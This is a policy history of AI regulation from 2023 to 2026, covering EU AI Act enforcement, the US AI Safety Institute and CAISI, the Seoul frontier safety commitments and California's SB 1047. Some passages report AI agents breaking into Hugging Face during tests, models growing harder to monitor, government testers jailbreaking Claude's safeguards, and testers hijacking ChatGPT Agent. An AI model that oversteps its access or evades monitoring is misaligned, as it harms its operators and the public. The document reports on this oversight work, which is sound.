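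The Office still depends on companies for most of what it knows. Only the developer has an exact record of how much computing power went into a model, so it is the first to know when the model crosses the threshold. It also assesses the model's risks and usually runs the tests. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The Office has opened other channels, including tools for complaints and whistleblowers, but these depend on employees being willing to use them.

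### The code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it left the detail to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. Independent experts wrote the code over several rounds of consultation. The Commission published the final version on 10 July, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties began. On 18 July it adopted guidelines on which companies and models the rules covered, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

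Academics, civil society groups and companies could all comment on the drafts, but the developers also had the advantage of separate workshops with the experts drafting the code. This made practical sense because the developers had to follow the code and knew how their own tests worked. It also gave them a chance to explain why a measure would not work without critics present to disagree.

Early drafts of the code of practice listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of a powerful model would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. The final safety chapter focuses on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Developers had reason to welcome a shorter list, but the drafters may also have judged that discrimination depends more on how a business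 uses a model than on the model itself, which would make the Act's high-risk rules the better tool.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. The law still applies to both companies, so Meta has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright.

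### Delay and the Omnibus

The duties for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, were due to start in August 2026. In July 2025 executives of large European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission for a two-year pause that would also have covered the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included a delay for high-risk systems.

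The Omnibus became law in July 2026. The National Law Review reported that the law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The companies thus got most of the delay they had wanted for high-risk systems, but not for models, whose duties had begun on time. The official text of July 2026 shows no change to the test for systemic risk. The Commission had its own reason to postpone the high-risk rules, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

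The EU therefore began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators had added last, before the high-risk rules from the Commission's original design. At the end of 2026, developers had to report serious incidents involving their most powerful models, but companies that used those models to reject job applicants did not yet have to meet the high-risk duties.

The Omnibus also prohibited selling or using AI systems in the EU that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) put the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaking the rules for general-purpose models.

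European companies kept lobbying for easier conditions. In April 2026 TechCentral.ie reported that Mistral had presented a 22-point plan in Brussels to speed up AI development, at a time when the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying.

### The first information requests

The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

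The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq dated them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. His date is more likely to be right, since his firm represents developers that deal with the Office, and 29 August was a Saturday. He described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

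One set of requests covered safety, including security, tests by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can do its own evaluation of the model.

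Incidents that summer made the safety questions more urgent. In July more than 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic reported similar events. In October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named both among the companies that had received requests for information from Brussels. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, suspected that some companies' warnings about human extinction were marketing, but she added that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous.

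On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. Sometimes, she said, the companies themselves did not know what their agents were doing, and they cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

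The Act may also have a legal gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and several of the summer's incidents happened in tests. Virkkunen maintained that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A developer could dispute this if the model had never been on the market, though OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents anyway.

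Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine, market restriction or finding of a breach against any developer under the model rules.

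## The American institute and the international network, 2023 to 2025

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, while in Britain for the Bletchley summit. The institute was part of NIST, the measurement agency. Unlike the AI Office in Brussels, it could not demand information from developers or fine them for misleading answers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, the institute would develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to study new risks. At the summit, the US Department of Commerce linked the institute to the companies' promises of July 2023 and the reporting duties in President Biden's executive order.

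### Money, staff and a disputed appointment

Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million to set up the institute, which Chuck Schumer's office called a down payment in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. But Congress had also cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 per cent, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the institute, Axios (2024) reported. NIST asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. In May 2025, Public Knowledge (2025) and allied groups were still urging Congress to grant it, and the institute's limit was still $10 million a year.

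Elizabeth Kelly directed the institute, and Elham Tabassi of NIST became its chief technology officer. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Christiano had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as intended, and had started a project for outside testing of frontier models, according to *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion*.

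A month earlier, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* had reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign if Christiano got the job. They feared for the institute's objectivity because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into preventing an AI catastrophe. One source said the department had rushed him through hiring. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Biden had ordered NIST to work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for this. But Kaushik understood why scientists used to careful measurement were uneasy about testing for hypothetical risks.

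VentureBeat relied on two anonymous sources, so its story does not show how many employees objected. Raimondo stood by her choice, and the department called the new leaders "the best in their fields" in a statement carried by Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. The reported complaint was about Christiano's beliefs, but his former job at OpenAI seems the more obvious conflict of interest, since the institute was about to test the company's models.

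House Science Committee members from both parties had already criticised NIST in December 2023 for planning to award research grants without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, the think tank that Ted Cruz later accused of having too much influence over Biden's order.

The institute also ran a consortium, which had more than 200 members when the Commerce Department launched it, according to the department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. Companies, universities and civil society groups could apply by describing the technical skills they offered. OpenAI and Anthropic joined in February 2024 to help develop guidelines for testing and risk management, SC Media reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Companies were thus helping to design the tests for their own models. The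 institute could hardly have hired enough engineers to do this work without them on its budget of $10 million a year.

### Companies ask Congress for a permanent institute

Biden had created the institute without a statute, so his successor could close it. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's executive order. At the end of that month Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, asked Congress to write the institute into law. According to Gastfriend's *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (2024), more than 45 organisations signed their letter.

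The two groups tried again on 21 October with a letter to the leaders of both parties (ITI and ARI, 2024). It had more than 60 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Lockheed Martin and several groups that campaign on AI risk also signed, but xAI did not. The signatories wanted Congress to authorise and fund research and pre-deployment testing, and warned that other countries might otherwise write the rules.

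The July letter was more direct about what companies would gain. In the passage the Federation of American Scientists (2024) published, the signatories said a statute would ensure that companies of all sizes "continue to have a voice" in developing standards and guidelines. Maria Cantwell and Todd Young's Senate bill provided for voluntary standards and tests. Companies would have had a stable contact in government and a say in its methods, without giving it power over their releases. They could also have pointed to federal testing when a state proposed something stricter. But campaigners with no products to sell also wanted the institute, and in 2023, before it existed, Anthropic had called for an extra $15 million for NIST.

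The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote that summer. Three of the bill's sponsors were Republicans, MeriTalk reported. Cruz objected that it would "codify" an institute run by White House political officials and "members of big tech". He proposed replacing the whole text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order and similar policies, but no other senator supported him. The House Science Committee passed its own version. The two bills differed on details such as which official would set up the institute, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024).

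Supporters hoped to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. In the last weeks of the session, NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* found that Republicans were the most optimistic about its chances. But a few Republican senators, including Cruz, would not agree. Schumer said that he and the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after Trump won the election. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that Cruz, the incoming committee chairman, saw the bills as an extension of the Democrats' approach to regulation. Young promised to reintroduce his bill and said he was "happy to call it something else".

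Nearly every large American developer had publicly asked for this law, but their support could not get it past a handful of determined opponents in the Senate. We can conclude less about the limits of lobbying, because signing a joint letter takes a company little effort and the letters do not show how hard anyone pushed in private.

### The agreements of August 2024

While Congress debated, the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each gave it access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* noted that the agreements went further than the White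 House commitments.

NIST did not say in its announcement who would control publication, how long testers would have with a model, or what either side could refuse. The institutes published the results of their first two tests under their own names. They gave each company the findings before it released its model, but published them four weeks after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after the release of OpenAI's o1. The British institute did not publish its biology findings either time. The two reports do not settle whether a company could have blocked an unwelcome one.

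TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* described the memoranda as voluntary and without penalties, unlike a safety bill then awaiting the California governor's decision. Sam Altman welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which TechRepublic took as a dig at California.

In October a national security memorandum made the institute the main federal contact for voluntary testing. The Center for AI Policy complained in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the new duties came with limited resources and no legal basis.

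### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They examined both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards, which are meant to block harmful answers. Both institutes said they had access for "a limited period", but neither disclosed how many days.

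In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers gave it a task and software tools, ran each command it proposed on an isolated computer, and returned the result, repeating this until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with each score beside the best score among the older models tested for comparison.

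| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

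The summary page for o1 gives 36 per cent for the apprentice-level tasks, but the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46. The report is probably right, since 36 was also Claude's score and someone may have copied it by mistake.

Many of the differences are tiny. On the American hacking challenges, Claude solved 13 of 40 and the best older model solved 14. The 18 that o1 solved look more impressive, but with so few challenges the standard error of its score is still large:

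√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.08

The margin of error is 8 percentage points, and o1 led by 10. Its lead is more convincing than the margin of error alone would make it, because o1 solved every challenge that any of the older models had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. The score counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. On a single attempt, o1 succeeded 35 per cent of the time on average.

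Scores from the two rounds are also hard to compare. The upgraded Claude averaged 57 per cent on the American machine-learning tasks in the first round. The second round tested it again, along with other older models, and the best of these scored 49 per cent. The institutes must have changed something other than the model, most likely the agent software or the way they ran the tasks.

In biology, Claude did worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice research questions. When the American testers let it use biology software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Software also improved o1's answers. Testing without software could therefore have understated what a trained biologist could do with either model.

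The tests of Claude's safeguards gave the clearest result. American testers used publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and got past the safeguards in most cases. British testers used both public jailbreaks and their own, and routinely got past the safeguards too. Anthropic received the findings before the model's release and went ahead anyway, as it was free to do. NIST noted that other models had the same weakness and that developers have further ways to prevent misuse.

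In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user with more time and money might get better results from the model. They also tested a version of o1 that lacked some of the final safeguards and often made mistakes when using tools. Testers worked around these faults, but a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

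OpenAI mentioned in its safety report on o1 that the two institutes had tested a version of the model, but it did not include their results.

### The Seoul commitments

The institutes could measure a model's capabilities, but they had no authority to decide how much risk was acceptable. Governments had left that decision to the companies at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

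A framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model gets close, the company has to add stronger safeguards before going further. At Seoul the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. None of the White House commitments had required a company to hold back a model. But each company would choose its own thresholds, run its own tests and remain free to rewrite its framework.

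Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so days before the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed in time for Paris. xAI had only a draft by then, and it later missed its own deadline for a final version. Mistral and Zhipu had published nothing, and the commitments set no penalty for being late.

Anthropic originally pledged in its framework to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is easy to understand, because a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival overtakes it. But it also removes the commitment to pause in a close race, when companies are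 under the most pressure to cut corners.

### An international network of unequal members

Governments also launched a network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit, and its members first met in San Francisco that November, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute*. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They planned to share research and work towards common ways of testing models, which could also spare developers from having to take ten different tests.

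The members had very different resources. The UK AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. Canada set aside C$50 million for its institute over five years. The American institute had $10 million, although most of the leading developers are based in the United States. It made up for some of the shortage by borrowing expertise. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, among others, helped it test o1, and in November 2024 it set up a taskforce on national security risks with several other agencies.

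Australia joined the international network of institutes without having an institute of its own. It was still setting one up in May 2026, when it signed a cooperation agreement with Britain, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

Only the EU's representative, the AI Office, could compel a frontier developer to cooperate. The British and American institutes did the most prominent testing and needed the companies' consent to do it. No member could use the Office's powers on behalf of the others.

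### Two new names

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its research is still broader than the new name suggests, and includes whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, whether people can keep control of them, and how they influence people's views. The institute also kept growing. Its *Fourth progress report* gave a figure of just over 30 researchers before the Seoul summit, and the institute has since grown to more than three times as many technical staff.

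The American change was more political. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute, and Kelly left the following month. She later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models her institute had tested. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation.

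Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The institute had already tested for the first two in 2024. Lutnick did not mention authenticating AI-generated content, which had been part of the original mandate. CAISI was also to look for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. The last task is odd for a testing body, because the people who measure the risks of American models would also have to argue against foreign rules on them.

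CAISI remained inside NIST and still relied on voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick called it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, much the same role Biden's memorandum had given the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for the institute, welcomed the continuation of its "core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie put it in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since he promised both to uphold national security standards and to keep them from limiting innovators. The taskforce on national security risks also survived, and by May 2026 it included more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

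OpenAI and Anthropic continued to cooperate with CAISI and its British counterpart, in some cases giving them deeper access than in 2024. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises what the two companies reported in 2025. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Its testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and could then impersonate the user in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers received versions of OpenAI's models without the usual refusals and found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse.

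Both bodies also attacked the filters that Anthropic uses to stop jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They had access to several early versions of the filters, some before release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The weaknesses they found led Anthropic to change how the filters were built. These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish, and they describe problems that the companies wanted to fix anyway. A finding that called for delaying a profitable model would have been a harder test of the companies' cooperation.

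## California's SB 1047 in 2024

California's legislature tried to require the largest developers to do much of what they had promised voluntarily. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Companies that had spoken in favour of regulation in general now had to take a position on a specific bill that was likely to reach the governor. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

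### What the bill required

The final text, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The first figure matched the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth as much computing power, so the bill would have applied only to their successors.

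The cost test would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. At half that price, the run costs $50 million, and a developer could use twice as many operations before the bill applied. From 2027, state officials could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from inflation adjustments.

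The developer of a covered model had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training began, follow it, and publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed;
- be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its own control;
- test before release whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests;
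- hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

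The bill let employees report violations or unreasonable risks to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, and it barred companies from punishing them for it. It required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It also directed California's Government Operations Agency to write guidance for developers and binding rules for auditors, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board had one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, but no member could have a financial interest in a company it regulated.

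A company could release a model without a licence or approval from any of these officials. It assessed its own model, and the attorney general could sue if the company failed to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, plus any damages a court awarded.

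### From a sworn prediction to reasonable care

The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March version of the bill, which had no cost threshold. Before training a covered model, developers would have to decide whether they could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities, including any that outside experts might add later. Those that could would certify this before training, under penalty of perjury, to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and be exempt from most of the other duties. Those that could not would have to put safeguards in place before training began.

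By June, the bill had passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, and Wiener had added the $100 million threshold. The Assembly's privacy committee then removed the early exemption, by then called the "limited duty exemption", so every covered developer would have to follow the same safety procedures. The committee also required outside audits from 2028 and let the Frontier Model Division update the compute threshold from 2027.

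The August amendments mostly did the opposite. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent its proposals to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It did not support the bill as written, and it promised to support an amended version only if legislators made every change it wanted. It objected mainly that the state could require specific safety measures and sue for large penalties before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic thought the science was too new for this. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

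Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence. Each developer would write and publish its own protocol, and the state would punish developers that had no protocol or lied about theirs. A protocol's content would matter in court only after a catastrophe, when a poor protocol would make the developer more likely to share liability. Anthropic argued that nobody blames a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

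Deterrence works less well for catastrophes than for ordinary accidents, because a company cannot pay for damage beyond its assets and insurance. Anthropic wrote that sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril". But other people would share the risk, and most victims of an attack would have had no say in the decision.

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August and said they took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, listed the amendments in an overview. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amendments.

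| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Before harm occurs, act only against missing or unused protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Partly granted: no compute-based penalty without harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible for any violation |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but its main powers went to an existing agency |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in liability | Granted |
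| Remove references to perjury and to deleting models | Granted |
| Drop a rule that developers and cloud companies charge uniform prices | Granted |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused: still 72 hours |
| Limit whistleblower protection to employees and to failures or lies involving the protocol | Mostly refused, with lighter duties for contractors |
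| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused |

Others besides Anthropic had asked for these changes. Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that start-ups and larger companies had both objected to uniform pricing, and that others had worried about the cost of a new regulator. A press report, *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, described the concessions as an effort to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google.

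In one respect, the amended bill gave the state less power than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic's proposal allowed enforcement against a company that trained a covered model without any safety protocol, even before anything went wrong. Under the final text, the attorney general could ask a court to order such a company to comply, but could not collect the compute-based penalty unless the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

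On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". No leading developer came closer to endorsing the bill in writing. Amodei called the burden feasible for companies like his, but he still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm occurred and thought the auditing rules were ambiguous.

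Anthropic was more critical of SB 1047 in 2025, when it endorsed Wiener's narrower successor bill and complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That criticism fits the July version of SB 1047, which Anthropic had opposed, better than the amended August version. Amodei had told Newsom that the amended bill required companies to adopt a protocol "whose details are up to them".

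### Objections to a state law

On the day that Amodei wrote to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models, because weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security and federal agencies have the relevant expertise. He wrote that every agency would be weaker if states competed for the few people who understood the subject, and that companies would face a "patchwork" of state laws.

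Kwon supported the aim of safe development and did not object to the tests, the audits or the shutdown requirement. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right. Kwon criticised the bill for giving safety enforcement to state officials, but he proposed no change to the duties themselves.

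Fifteen months earlier, Sam Altman had asked Congress for an agency that could refuse or withdraw a developer's licence. OpenAI now opposed SB 1047, which let developers release models without anyone's permission. The two positions are consistent if OpenAI objected only to regulation by a state, since Altman had asked for a national agency. But Kwon also argued that SB 1047 would slow innovation, and the licensing Altman had proposed would slow it more.

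The federal bills that Kwon listed were no substitute for the duties in SB 1047. OpenAI had endorsed one bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a legal basis, one on researchers' access to computing and one on AI education. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" Biden's executive order, although companies had signed the separate White House commitments of July 2023, not the order. The order's reporting duties were compulsory but lasted only until the next president revoked them.

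Amodei agreed in principle that the federal government might be the best place for such rules, but he doubted that Congress would act in "the necessary window of time", which he put at one to three years for serious misuse. He was right in the short term, since Congress ended 2024 without passing even the bill for the voluntary institute.

The bill partly addressed the complaint that state laws would create a patchwork of rules. It did not apply where federal law preempted it, and it required the state's guidance and auditing rules to be consistent with those of the U.S. AI Safety Institute and NIST. Companies that could spend more than $100 million on one training run could have managed a single state law like this, but the complaint would be stronger if ten states each passed a different version.

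Other opponents objected both to state action and to the bill's content. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said that federal authorities were already addressing the issue and that the bill's requirements were confusing and infeasible. The trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill. Microsoft, a TechNet member, had proposed federal licensing in 2023, which would have been stricter than SB 1047, but its membership alone does not show that it shared TechNet's position on the bill.

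Several California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill. In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) said the amendments had added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". Lofgren had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, and Kwon quoted her. Reincorporating would probably not have helped a company that still sold its model in the state, because the bill did not define developers by the location of their headquarters. A company could have avoided the rules by withholding its model from California, but that would have been expensive.

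### Start-ups, open models and uses

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with large investments in AI start-ups, said in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry". Y Combinator, which funds and trains new start-ups, organised founders against the bill.

SB 1047 would have imposed duties on very few start-ups, because it covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for one model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's covered model (training it further on new data). The main risk to small companies was indirect, because many of them build on models that larger developers, above all Meta, let anyone download. If the bill had made Meta stop releasing such models, those start-ups would have lost a free source of technology.

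Some fears about open models were mistaken. The bill's shutdown requirement, which critics called a compulsory "kill switch", covered only copies that the developer controlled. The privacy committee wrote that people who download models could "rest easy" on this point.

The bill was also harder on open developers because, before releasing a model, developers had to consider what others might later do to it, including removing its safeguards. Meta could not prevent people from removing safeguards once they had downloaded a copy.

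The privacy committee used a rough calculation to show how little work a dangerous modification might take. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that training data. The June version of the bill held the original developer responsible until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, almost a third of the minimum for a covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety after any fine-tuning below that limit.

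The final text may have solved this problem by accident. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the text gave the original developer no duty for cheaply altered copies, which were the main worry. Calvin described the $10 million figure as protection for people who fine-tune models, so the wording looks like a drafting error that a court would have had to resolve.

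Even without that loophole, the bill would have stopped the release of an open model only if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or damage on a similar scale. A developer would not have been responsible for an attack if its model had made no material difference to the attacker. Developers of open models without such dangers would still have faced testing, paperwork and some legal uncertainty. The bill was meant to prevent the irrevocable release of models that help people make biological weapons.

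AI researchers were divided over the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, opposed it. Li feared that developers would stop sharing the models that university researchers depend on. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, and Hinton called its approach "very sensible".

Opponents also argued that the law should regulate what people do with a model. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* described the whole dispute as a question of whether to blame an AI or the person who used it. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar case against the EU's model rules a year earlier. Regulating use is poorly suited to the harms in SB 1047, because someone who wants help with a weapon has no reason to obey a rule about use. The blogger thezvi made this point in *Newsom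 Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that restrictions on use cannot be enforced on users, let alone on the systems themselves.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed it a day later by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener's press releases gave the counts as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. Newsom then had a month to decide.

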